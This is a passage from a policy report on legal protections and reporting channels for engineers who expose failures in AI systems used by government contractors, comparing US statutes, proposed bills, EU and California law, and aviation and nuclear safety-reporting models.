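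Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026) reported that the House passed S. 4631 with an amendment on 2 December, after the postponement on 30 November. The bill must now return to the Senate. The article did not describe the amendment, but it may concern intelligence contractors, given the House's position in July. If the two chambers do not agree before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

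Even if it becomes law, the bill will do little for an engineer who reports a failure that involved no misconduct, because it keeps the same five categories of information and the same recipients. It would protect an engineer who refuses to falsify an error rate much better than one who reports that the rate has risen.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI staff from retaliation whether or not their work involves a government contract. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties, and it has not become law. It would cover independent contractors as well as employees, and it would protect reports made to a supervisor, who is often the first person an engineer tells about a problem.

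An employee would complain to the Labor Department, not to an inspector general. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal fees. Employers could not avoid the law through an arbitration agreement.

Double back pay could make a large difference. An engineer on $200,000 who spent two years out of work would recover $400,000 in back pay under the contractor statutes and $800,000 under the bill, before interest. A company that expects to pay double may think harder before dismissing a whistleblower. The extra $400,000 would also help cover losses that are hard to prove, such as slower career progress.

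Grassley argues that too many people in AI feel unable to speak up and that Congress needs insiders' help to keep pace with the industry. The gaps in current private-sector protections support this argument. Employers might object that staff could describe ordinary disagreements about research as safety problems. The bill limits this risk by requiring a reasonable belief and defining the reports it protects, though its reference to dangers that AI "may pose" leaves room for dispute.

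The bill offers no reward for reporting a serious danger. An engineer who lost their job for reporting one would receive compensation only after a successful complaint. Omitting a reward keeps the bill simple and avoids giving anyone a financial reason to exaggerate. However, an engineer who expects to be shut out of the industry would have to rely on a court to estimate decades of lost earnings.

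For contractor staff, the bill would work best as an addition to the existing statutes. It could help an engineer at a model supplier that is not a subcontractor, and it would keep the agency that bought the system from judging the complaint. But it might not protect the benefits engineer who reports the 9 percent rate unless the errors broke federal law or managers had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The proposed amendment to the annual defence bill would cover contractor staff more directly.

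### California and the European Union

California already has a law of this kind, but it covers very few people. Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester at a leading lab would qualify, but a salesperson there who learned that a government customer was using a dangerous version of a model probably would not, nor would an outside consultant.

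The employee can report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The report can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the reporter every month. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the employer needs clear and convincing evidence to defend itself, as under the federal statutes.

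SB 53 would not help the benefits engineer because their employer builds a claims screener, not a frontier model. California's general whistleblower law is more useful, since it protects employees at any company if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. It could protect the engineer for reporting a false certificate, but it would again be difficult to apply if accuracy declined without any deception.

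The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group, including employees, self-employed contractors, job applicants, former staff and people who work for subcontractors and suppliers. An engineer at a model supplier would therefore not need to prove that the supplier was formally a subcontractor. The directive can also protect someone who left the company before reporting, which the US Senate bill does not.

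The Directive applies to breaches in listed areas of EU law, and public procurement has been one of them from the start. Faking test results to win a contract could fall within that area. Poor performance after the award is less clearly covered, because EU procurement law deals mainly with how governments choose suppliers and change contracts. Breaches of the AI Act are on the list from 2 August 2026. A contractor's failure to report a serious incident with a benefits screener could then be a reportable breach, if the relevant duty is already in force. The AI Act's duties begin in stages, so an engineer should check this before reporting.

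The EU definition of a breach has an advantage over the US statutes because it includes acts that defeat the purpose of the rules as well as acts that are plainly unlawful. If a contractor divided a batch of discriminatory refusals into dozens of small entries so that none looked serious, an engineer could report the practice without proving that each entry broke the law. A decline in a screener's accuracy that was nobody's fault would still be outside the definition unless the contractor had failed in a duty to monitor or correct it.

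A whistleblower in the EU can report through an internal channel or to a public authority. The recipient must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, which an authority can extend to six in justified cases. If the authority takes no appropriate action in that time, the whistleblower can go public and keep the Directive's protection. The whistleblower can also go public immediately if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The US contractor statutes do not list journalists as recipients of protected reports, even when the fault is dangerous or the agency is slow to act.

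The EU burden of proof is also easier for the employee. If someone shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes that the two are connected, and the employer must show that it had proper grounds for its actions. But the Directive sets no fixed sum or multiple of back pay, so compensation depends on national law and can vary a good deal between countries. The Directive does not require governments to pay rewards.

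European protection is weakest for defence contracts. The Directive excludes procurement breaches with defence or security aspects unless specific EU laws cover them, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. An engineer in Europe who finds that a targeting tool misidentifies vehicles may therefore have to rely on national law, while an American counterpart could use 10 U.S.C. 4701 unless the customer was an intelligence agency.

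## Secrecy duties and the handling of reports

A contractor that is legally barred from dismissing an engineer over a report can still sue the engineer over the documents attached to it. If the documents are classified, sending them to someone not authorized to receive them can be a crime. An engineer therefore needs to know what kind of information a report contains before choosing who should receive it.

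### Confidentiality agreements

Most AI companies make their staff sign confidentiality agreements. A standard federal contract clause, FAR 52.203-19, bars contractors from requiring employees or subcontractors to sign or obey internal agreements that restrict them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse on a government contract to an authorised investigator, such as an inspector general. Contractors must also tell their staff that any older restrictions of this kind no longer apply. The Pentagon's purchasing rules, *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, bar the department from awarding contracts to companies that require such agreements.

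The clause covers only reports of waste, fraud or abuse made to investigators or law enforcement, and a contracting officer is normally neither. A screener that has become less accurate through nobody's fault may not count as waste, fraud or abuse. The contractor statutes protect some of the reports that the clause leaves out, and no agreement can waive the rights they give. A contractor therefore cannot use a confidentiality agreement to justify dismissing an engineer who tells the contracting officer about a serious danger to patients. If a report falls outside both the clause and the statutes, the agreement probably still binds the engineer.

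Broad agreements can also keep people quiet even when no court would enforce them. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, until it dropped the practice in May 2024 after press reports. In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over agreements that made no exception for reports to the SEC. An agency buying AI could require every agreement to include one plain sentence telling staff that they may report an AI incident to the inspector general, the contracting officer or the agency's AI oversight office without asking the company.

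### Trade secrets and patient records

A contractor may treat its source code and unpublished test results as trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from federal and state trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal, such as a qui tam complaint.

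The benefits engineer could therefore send the inspector general the old test file and the certificate that contradicts it. The immunity is less certain if the engineer knows only that accuracy has fallen, because that may not suggest that anyone broke the law. Congress could extend the immunity to confidential reports of AI incidents.

The 2016 Act does not cover disclosures to the press, so an engineer who gave a contractor's source code to a newspaper could not rely on it. Christopher Wylie told a newspaper how Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes him as one of the few tech whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements.

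An employee who reports to the right person may still be sued. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court let the case continue because he had not yet shown that he met the conditions for immunity. An employer can also sue for breach of contract, which the immunity does not expressly cover. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee of a defence contractor copied almost 11 gigabytes of files before bringing a qui tam suit. The Ninth Circuit held that she had broken her confidentiality agreement and that public policy did not excuse such indiscriminate copying.

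An engineer is safer taking only what the report needs, from files they already have permission to open. A version number and a date will usually identify a model, so copying the model itself would add legal risk and prove little more.

Health privacy rules have their own exception. Staff of a hospital, or of a company that handles its patients' records, may give those records to a health oversight agency or a lawyer if they believe in good faith that the hospital's care endangers patients. The engineer who traced the tenfold drug dose could probably use this exception, though removing the patients' names would still be wise.

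### Classified information

FAR 52.203-19 does not override the separate agreement that people with security clearances sign with the government. The Pentagon's rules also state that they give no right to disclose classified information beyond what other laws allow. A recipient must have the right clearance, a need to know and a secure way to receive the material. People on the contractor statutes' list of recipients, including the contractor's own compliance manager, may lack all three. Filing under seal does not remove the clearance requirement either, so an engineer should arrange with the government how to file a qui tam complaint before putting classified facts in it.

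The Pentagon inspector general's hotline accepts classified complaints over the department's secure networks. An engineer without access to those networks can ask for a secure meeting and wait until then to describe the fault.

Intelligence contractors have a route to Congress under a 1998 law, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act. An employee takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who normally has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious deficiency in an intelligence activity, so a faulty image recognition system could qualify even if nobody had broken a rule, which makes the law better suited to AI failures in this respect than the contractor statutes are.

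The reporting process is weakest at the agency head, who can withhold a complaint from Congress. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine both credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it past the deadline on the Justice Department's advice. Congress received the complaint only after the dispute became public. An agency head who wanted to keep a secret AI system running could try to withhold a complaint in the same way, with much less publicity.

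### The November 2026 order on Congress

On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting*. It requires contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House and the relevant agency of any "pending or future congressional request" about their communications or work with the executive branch (Higham, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*, 2026). They must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers covered by executive privilege, a doctrine that lets presidents keep some communications confidential. Agencies must consider ending the contracts of companies that disobey or barring them from new ones. Prime contractors are responsible for their subcontractors (Inquisitr, *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to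 Congress*, 2026).

These duties apply to companies and are triggered by a request from Congress, so the order's wording does not cover an engineer who writes to a member of Congress on their own initiative. The contractor statutes protect such a report if its content qualifies, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. It is less clear whether the order applies if the member's staff reply with questions, because their reply is a congressional request about the contractor's work but is sent to the engineer, not the company. A self-employed consultant with a federal contract is a contractor and would probably have to give notice of the request.

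The order could still expose the engineer indirectly. If a congressional committee receives the engineer's sample and asks the contractor for its test files, the contractor must tell the White House and the benefits agency about the request. The officials who chose the screener therefore learn of the inquiry at the start and may guess who prompted it. Those officials can also tell the contractor what to withhold. The contractor's emails and monthly reports to the agency are easier to describe as executive branch communications than test results that never left the company, which are hard to describe that way.

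A Justice Department opinion of 10 August 2026 had already extended executive privilege to some exchanges with private advisers. According to Gibson Dunn's *DOJ’s Office of Legal Counsel Memo on Executive Privilege*, the exchanges must be confidential and involve or reflect communications with the President or his direct advisers. Under that opinion, messages between a model developer's chief executive and the White House about a large military purchase might qualify, but a routine email about a benefits screener rarely would.

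According to the order, agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if it may reach Congress. That concern is reasonable for military plans, but much less so for the error rate of a benefits system. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, as calling the order "clearly unconstitutional". She also pointed out that whistleblower law protects people who disclose misconduct to Congress, but not companies that lose contracts for answering its requests. In *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* (2026), Tillipman argues that contractors must choose between risking their business now and facing contempt proceedings later.

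A cautious contractor may go further than the order requires and tell staff to communicate with Congress only through its lawyers. Such a policy cannot waive the engineer's statutory rights. If the contractor dismissed the engineer for ignoring the policy, it might invoke the exception for retaliation that an official has ordered. This argument should fail, because an order to withhold documents does not direct the contractor to retaliate.

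Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and plan many investigations, so committees may be more willing to listen to contractors' staff. The White House budget office still has to write guidance on the order, and companies may challenge it in court. Until the order's limits are clearer, an engineer who wants to stay unidentified is probably safer reporting first to an inspector general than to a committee.

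### Handling a report

An office that receives a report needs evidence from the contractor, but asking for it can reveal who made the report. Much of the work of handling reports is managing this risk.

People who report anonymously can still answer investigators' questions through an online mailbox that they open with a case number and password. Under the Pentagon's rules, a retaliation complaint cannot be anonymous. The employee must sign it, and the inspector general tells the contractor and the head of the agency about any investigation. Otherwise, the inspector general may reveal information about the employee only with the employee's consent, when the law requires it, or when it is necessary for the investigation.

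The rules also require a retaliation complaint to identify the violation of law, rule or regulation that the original report alleged. This makes little sense for an engineer who reported a danger that didn't violate any rule. People filling out a form for AI incidents should describe what happened, and the office should decide which legal category applies.

To check the benefits screener without telling the contractor, the office can begin with the agency's own records, which contain each claim and the decision on it. It could draw 400 recent decisions and ask experienced caseworkers to work out the right answers without seeing what the screener decided. A true error rate of 9 percent would produce about 36 errors, compared with 12 at the certified rate of 3 percent. At 20 minutes per decision, the check would take about 133 hours, or less than two weeks for two people.

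If the contractor is about to update the system, the office should act before the logs and the model version are lost. It should send a preservation letter listing the inputs, outputs, settings and versions that the contractor must keep. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, and a contractor that has received such a letter will struggle to describe a later deletion as routine. The letter should ask for more than the office needs, because a request for one test file would cast suspicion on the few people who could open it. The office could instead request every test since the contract began, which could have come from an ordinary audit.

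If the contractor rents access to the model from a supplier, the supplier may withdraw the old version, so the supplier needs a letter too. The office can also run a few hundred fixed test claims through the system on the day it opens the case and save the answers. If the same claims produce a clearly different error rate a month later, something has probably changed, even if the version number is the same. For files it can copy, the office should record a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that will no longer match if anyone alters the file.

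Judging a technical claim takes skill, and it can also take many test runs. A fault that appears once in 200 runs has only a 5 percent chance of appearing in ten attempts, so an office that closed the case after ten would reject nearly every true report of such a fault. The office would need about 600 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault.

The findings determine who should hear about the case next. An inspector general with reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a federal crime must report it to the Attorney General. The office should report a breach of contract to the contracting officer. If patients are in danger, it should tell the hospital the same day, without waiting to establish who is at fault. The office should send the evidence without the reporter's name unless the reporter agrees to be named. It should record when the report arrived, because a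 later reward may depend on the date.

The office can't share everything with the whistleblower during an investigation, but it can confirm receipt, name the body handling the case and say when the case has closed. An engineer who hears nothing for six months may conclude that nobody has read the report and go to a journalist, losing most of the legal protection described above.

### How many reports to expect

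The SEC's whistleblower programme gives some idea of how many reports a reward programme may have to handle. It received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and rewarded 47 people. In fiscal 2025 it received about 27,000 tips and rewarded 48 people, or about one for every 560 tips.

That ratio is not a success rate, because most people rewarded in 2025 sent their tips years earlier, and most of the 2025 tips that lead to awards will do so years from now. The ratio also compares people with tips, and one person can send many tips. Two people sent around 12,000 of the 2025 tips, and without those tips the ratio would be about one in 310. A good tip can also help the SEC without earning an award, for example if the penalty is below $1 million. To calculate a success rate, the SEC would have to follow all the tips from one year until it had closed every resulting case, and count the tips that helped.

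The figures are more useful for estimating how many staff are needed. At 27,000 tips a year, about 108 arrive each working day, and a first reading of half an hour each would occupy about seven people full time. An AI programme that received 1 percent as many would get about one report each working day. If one in ten of those reports needed the 133-hour check, the checks would take about 3,600 hours a year, enough work for roughly two full-time staff.

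The number of reports could grow quickly, since anyone can now use a chatbot to write hundreds of plausible complaints. The office should group reports by author and by the AI system they concern before its engineers read them, so that one persistent sender does not delay everyone else's reports.

### Choosing the receiving office

The agency that bought the system often wants to keep it running, especially if it has dismissed the caseworkers the system replaced. The table compares five possible hosts, including two kinds of independent body.

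| Host | Independence | Technical skill | Clearance for secret work | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's inspector general | Separate from managers, but the President can dismiss them | Good auditors, usually few AI specialists | Usually suits the agency's own work | Moderate, since the office belongs to the agency but does not run the system |
| Justice Department | Answers to the President | Can hire outside experts | Good | Moderate, since it also defends agencies in court |
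| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of the Commerce Department | Strong on advanced models | Some cleared staff | Depends on developers' cooperation |
| Government Accountability Office | Works for Congress | Some technologists, mainly for audits | Good, but intelligence agencies may resist | Low |
| New independent board | Depends on its design | Could hire specialists | Would take time to build | Low |

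The Justice Department has the most power over a dishonest contractor, but it looks for violations, so it would probably pay little attention to a report that a model has slowly become less accurate. Engineers worried about their own mistakes may also not want to report to a prosecutor first.

Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could probably tell a real fault from a misunderstanding faster than anyone else, but the Center has no power to punish a contractor. Developers also give it access to their models voluntarily, and they may become more cautious if its testers are investigating tips from the developers' employees.

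For most contracts, the inspector general is the best starting point. The office is already on the statutes' list of recipients, can subpoena documents and usually knows the agency's systems. It is short of AI specialists, but this can be fixed. Congress created a joint committee of inspectors general in 2020 to oversee pandemic spending, and the committee's data analysts helped offices that could not easily have hired their own. A similar shared team could check technical claims for all inspectors general, and the Center could lend testers when a case involved an advanced model.

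The independence of inspectors general is harder to secure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once. A federal judge later held that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate them. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the inspectors general's joint council, and several offices' websites, including their online hotline forms, went offline. An engineer reporting a problem with a system that the White House favours therefore has reason to want a second recipient for the report.

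The Government Accountability Office could fill that role, since it is also on the list and is not part of the executive branch. It cannot punish a contractor, but it can investigate and report its findings to Congress. Its independence is now in question. In November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior White House budget official, to a 15-year term leading the office, Government Executive reported. Ueland promised to oversee the administration, including the work he had helped to run. Because the office works for Congress, the White House might also treat its questions to contractors as congressional requests under the November order.

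A new board could avoid some of these problems if Congress gave its members fixed terms, its own budget and the power to demand records. The nuclear safety board that investigated the Hanford plant shows that specialists outside the agency can be very useful. Setting up a board with enough engineers who hold security clearances might take years. In the meantime, Congress could require an inspector general who has not decided on a serious AI report within 60 days to send a copy to the Government Accountability Office, through a secure channel if the case is classified.

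## Reporting without blame

An engineer who has made an honest mistake has little reason to report it to an inspector general, whose job is partly to find out who is at fault. Some industries therefore run separate systems for learning from reported errors. The best known is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

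### The aviation system

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over handling the reports. Croxton and colleagues describe NASA as a neutral third party.

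Each report comes with a strip bearing the sender's name and phone number. At least two analysts read the report. Many of the program's analysts are retired pilots or controllers. If the report describes a current hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert the FAA or the airport. They may also phone the sender for details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the sender as proof of filing. Before the report enters a public database, staff remove the names and generalize any dates, times and other details that could identify someone.

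The FAA has promised not to use these reports as evidence against the people who send them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension on these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit to hold a licence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
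- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA sends reports of those, with names attached, to the FAA and to either accident investigators or the Justice Department.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, or about 400 each working day. An AI programme with 1 percent of that volume would get about four a day. Some pilots report out of self-interest. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have noticed, and that reporting the error to NASA can protect against an FAA penalty. The totals therefore don't measure how common an error is, since a rise may only mean that more pilots are worried about the FAA.

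The same offer would mean much less to an AI engineer. The FAA can be lenient because it issues the licence, but nobody needs a federal licence to build a benefits screener. The engineer mainly fears the employer, and a promise from the government does not bind the employer.

A second type of airline scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, addresses this. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report. If the committee accepts it, the FAA does not seek a penalty and the airline generally agrees not to discipline the employee. The committee rejects reports involving crime, drug or alcohol use, intentional falsification, or deliberate disregard for safety. An AI contract could set up a similar committee with members from the contractor, the agency and the engineering staff.

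Removing names would also work less well for AI than for aviation. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, but perhaps six engineers maintain the benefits screener, so a description of the fault might identify both the system and the person who found it. The office could publish only the type of failure and release reports in quarterly batches. Other agencies would get less detail and get it later, so urgent warnings would still have to go out at once.

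### Nuclear plants

Workers at US civil nuclear plants can raise a safety concern with their employer or go directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC encourages them to try the employer first but does not require it. It stations inspectors at each operating plant, so a worker can often report in person. The NRC may send inspectors to look into the concern, or it may ask the plant's owner to do so without telling the owner who raised it.

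NRC rules forbid retaliation by plant owners and their contractors and subcontractors, and the NRC can fine a company that breaks them. A worker who faces retaliation has to seek reinstatement or compensation separately through the Labor Department, under the law that Walter Tamosaitis used at Hanford.

The NRC is also lenient towards companies in some cases. It generally does not issue a formal citation for a minor violation if the plant's owner restores compliance and enters the problem in its own system for tracking corrections, although it still can if the violation was wilful. This policy is closer to what an AI contractor needs than NASA's scheme, which protects individuals.

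Reporting directly to a regulator helps only if the regulator acts. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, objected to the way the plant moved all of a reactor's fuel into a cooling pool during refuelling. He later took the problem to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose inspector general found that its staff had known about the practice for years. In 1996, after *Time* magazine reported the story, the NRC ordered the company that ran the plant to have an independent body oversee how it handled employees' concerns. An agency that buys AI could impose a similar condition on a contractor that has punished an engineer for reporting a fault.

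### How the Pentagon programme would work

Section 1501 of the annual defence bill would apply some of these ideas to military AI. The May draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would direct the Pentagon to borrow from established safety reporting programmes and to "emphasize non-punitive reporting". Unlike NASA's system, it would make reporting compulsory. The Secretary of Defense would have to require "prompt" reports of every covered incident and vulnerability, using the broad definitions discussed earlier. The draft sets no deadline in hours or days and no penalty for failing to report.

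The reports would go to an official whom the Secretary chooses. Suppose an Army targeting tool starts to mistake ambulances for military trucks after an update. The official would sort the report into one of three levels:

- If other services use the same model, the problem may need a department-wide response. The Secretary must then require a written plan to correct it and confirm that any measures in the plan are in place before the tool remains in use.
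- If the fault affects only the Army's tool, the response is at programme level. The official coordinates whatever the Secretary considers appropriate, such as retesting or limits on where soldiers can use the tool.
- If one base has chosen the wrong setting, the response is local, and the draft requires no central action.

The rule on department-wide problems is the strictest part of the programme, since it could keep a faulty system out of use until somebody has checked the repair. Commanders who depend on the tool will prefer a programme-level response, which has no such rule, and this puts pressure on the official who chooses the level. Under the draft, the person who made the report cannot challenge that choice.

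The official would also study trends and issue alerts. An engineer at one contractor might report the ambulance error in the same month that a sailor reports that a Navy system misreads hospital ships. The official may be the only person who sees both reports and can find out that the systems share a model.

The official would need records to investigate, and the contractor often holds them. The draft calls for a way to get timely access to logs, system data and information about the model, but it does not expressly require companies to hand them over. The Pentagon would probably have to write that duty into its contracts. If an older contract lacks such a term, the official might have no way to check a report.

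From 2027 to 2031, the Secretary would send Congress an annual report with the number of incidents and vulnerabilities at each level, the main trends, the corrective action taken and any recommended policy changes. The report would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. If it showed 400 reports and none at department level, Congress could ask why. The draft omits figures on retaliation complaints and on the time taken to fix each fault, and Congress should require those too.

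### What the promise to reporters covers

The draft would create a protected reporting channel for members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and "subcontractors at any tier". Even a firm that labels images for a subcontractor of a subcontractor could report directly to the Pentagon.

The protection for people who use the channel is much narrower. The Secretary must ensure that a person who reports in good faith does not, "on the basis of that report alone", suffer adverse contract action, adverse personnel action or other retaliation "by the Department". The draft does not mention retaliation by the reporter's employer, which is the main danger for a contractor's engineer.

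The draft's ban on adverse personnel action seems to cover only the Department, because the phrase "otherwise retaliated against" suggests that all three items in the list are things the Department might do. A lawyer might argue that "by the Department" applies only to the last item, so that the ban covers private employers too. The draft also gives a dismissed engineer nowhere to complain and no right to compensation.

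The engineer would have to fall back on the contractor protection statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701. It would probably help someone who reported that the tool mistook ambulances for trucks. But an engineer who used the Pentagon's channel to report a slow, unexplained loss of accuracy in a system that orders spare parts could then lose their job and have no clear remedy under either law.

The word "alone" weakens the promise further, because an official could cite the report together with another reason, such as a late delivery. The contributing-factor test in the contractor statute is easier for an employee to meet. Wiley warned in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* that the wording "may offer less security than contractors may hope for". The protection does need some limit, because the Pentagon must be able to end a contract for a dangerous tool even if the contractor was the first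 to report the danger. A better rule would let the Pentagon act on the fault but forbid it to treat the contractor more harshly for reporting it.

The promise also covers only reports made through the protected channel. The draft leaves unclear whether a programme manager who sends a compulsory report by the ordinary route gets the same protection. It also does not require the official to remove names. It protects sensitive, proprietary and classified information, which may not include a reporter's identity. The official would work for the department that bought the system, whereas NASA is separate from the FAA.

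The draft offers no reward. Its promise comes only from the Department of Defense, so the Justice Department could still use a report in a fraud case, and a private relator could still sue.

Congress could close the largest gap by adding one sentence: "A report under this section is a protected disclosure under section 4701, and no contractor or subcontractor may retaliate against an employee for making it." Engineers could then use section 4701's complaint procedure even if the incident they reported broke no rule.

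### Progress through Congress

The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The programme seems to be still in the bill, because the House's official record of the passed bill lists 10 U.S.C. 2224b, the new section of law for the programme.

The table of contents of the Senate committee's bill, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), lists no matching programme, and its section 1501 is about space systems. But according to a summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee, the bill would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, including "a centralized incident reporting repository". A repository could store reports without providing a protected channel or requiring anyone to fix anything. The summary also mentions a study of whistleblower protections in the Pentagon and a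 review of its use of nondisclosure agreements.

On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating its bill, but the motion needed 60 votes. There was no sign of a final act by early December. Since the 1970s, Congress has on average completed the defence bill 45 days into the fiscal year, in mid-November. The negotiators could adopt the House programme, settle for the Senate's repository, combine them or drop both.

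### A national hub

In June 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a proposal by Croxton and colleagues for a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub. It would be open to companies, researchers, civil society groups and the public, and cover both civilian and military AI. They estimated it would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

They would place the hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not punish companies. They preferred it to the government's cybersecurity agency, which they thought lacked the expertise to handle harms such as algorithmic discrimination. The choice follows the same reasoning as the use of NASA in aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, also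 treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as an important part of the design.

The hub would use the OECD's definitions, so it would accept reports of hazards as well as incidents. Its forms would ask for as little information as possible, and reporters could choose to reveal their names only to its staff. Contributors could get earlier or fuller access to the data if they let the hub share a redacted version of their report. A hospital supplier that reported a dosing fault might then learn that two other suppliers had seen the same fault. This access is a useful incentive for companies, but it would do little for an engineer who is afraid of losing their job.

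For employees, Croxton and colleagues recommended whistleblower protections like those in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. Congress would have to pass these protections, because NIST could not stop an employer from firing someone.

The proposal is less clear about enforcement. Hub staff could share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, but should take steps to "minimize retribution" against organisations that came forward. A company's lawyers would want to know what those steps were before letting anyone file. Pilots know from NASA's rules which reports it will pass on with names attached, and the hub would need an equally definite list.

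The idea still has supporters. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) repeated the case for the hub, and *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that another nonprofit, the Future Society, had called for a national database. In June 2026, bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) included a national database of AI flaws.

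### How rewards and learning conflict

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge, which is meant for learning, from formal incident reports to a government body. The Office of Rep. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require the second type, making certain AI developers report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of learning of them, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9477*. Failure to report could cost up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a separate violation. The public could not see the reports, but the department could use them for enforcement.

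A company facing such rules will probably file on time and have its lawyers write the report. They may write that "an accuracy variance was identified in certain outputs" and leave out that two engineers had warned about the training data in March, which is the part other companies could learn from.

Rewards make this caution more reasonable, because an honest report can increase a company's legal risk for past work even though it lowers the risk for future work. If the benefits contractor reports that its error rate has been 9 percent since the contract began, a relator may use the report to argue that every earlier invoice was false. Later invoices carry less risk because once the agency knows about the 9 percent, the contractor is no longer hiding anything, and an accurate invoice is not a fraud.

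A learning scheme can also take away a whistleblower's reward. The False Claims Act generally requires courts to dismiss a qui tam suit that repeats allegations already made public in certain ways, including in a federal report. A relator can avoid dismissal as an "original source", for example by giving the government the information before it became public. If an incident hub published the contractor's 9 percent rate in April, an engineer who first approached the government in May might have to argue that the old test file added enough new information.

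Immunity, however, can reward concealment. A contractor that has hidden a fault for a year could report it the week before an auditor arrives and ask for leniency. If leniency covered the conduct itself, the company would keep what it gained by staying silent. The aviation rules prevent this by setting a 10-day limit for reports and excluding deliberate violations.

Congress could also protect incident reports without protecting the conduct they describe. Under a 2005 law on patient safety, hospitals can analyse medical errors in documents that courts generally can't use as evidence, but the original patient records stay available. An AI law could similarly protect a contractor's account of why its screener failed, while leaving test files, emails and certificates open to investigators. Engineers could then write candidly, and a manager could not keep an existing test file secret by attaching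 it to the report.

Federal law already gives companies some incentive to report quickly. Under the False Claims Act, a court may reduce what a company pays from triple the government's loss to double if the company discloses everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any case begins and without knowing of an investigation. For an invoice that overcharged by $250,000, this would reduce the payment from $750,000 to $500,000, before penalties. The reduction helps a company that has just discovered a fraud, but one that has made an honest mistake needs to know that it will pay only what it owes.

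### Separating honest failure from concealment

A programme could offer leniency for a limited time and pay rewards only for exposing what a company hid after that. The following rules are an illustration and use the deadlines in the notice clause set out earlier:

1. A contractor that sends a first notice within 72 hours of discovery, and a full report within 15 days, faces no fine, exclusion from future contracts or lower performance rating because of the failure. It must correct the fault, keep the records and return any money it was not entitled to.
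2. Leniency does not apply to a deliberate failure, a report that someone knows is false, or a fault that the contractor knew about before the 72 hours began.
3. Employees who report get the same protection from their employer, even if they caused the fault by mistake.
4. An office outside the purchasing agency receives the reports. It gives each employee a dated receipt and shares the report without the name, except where there is evidence of a crime.
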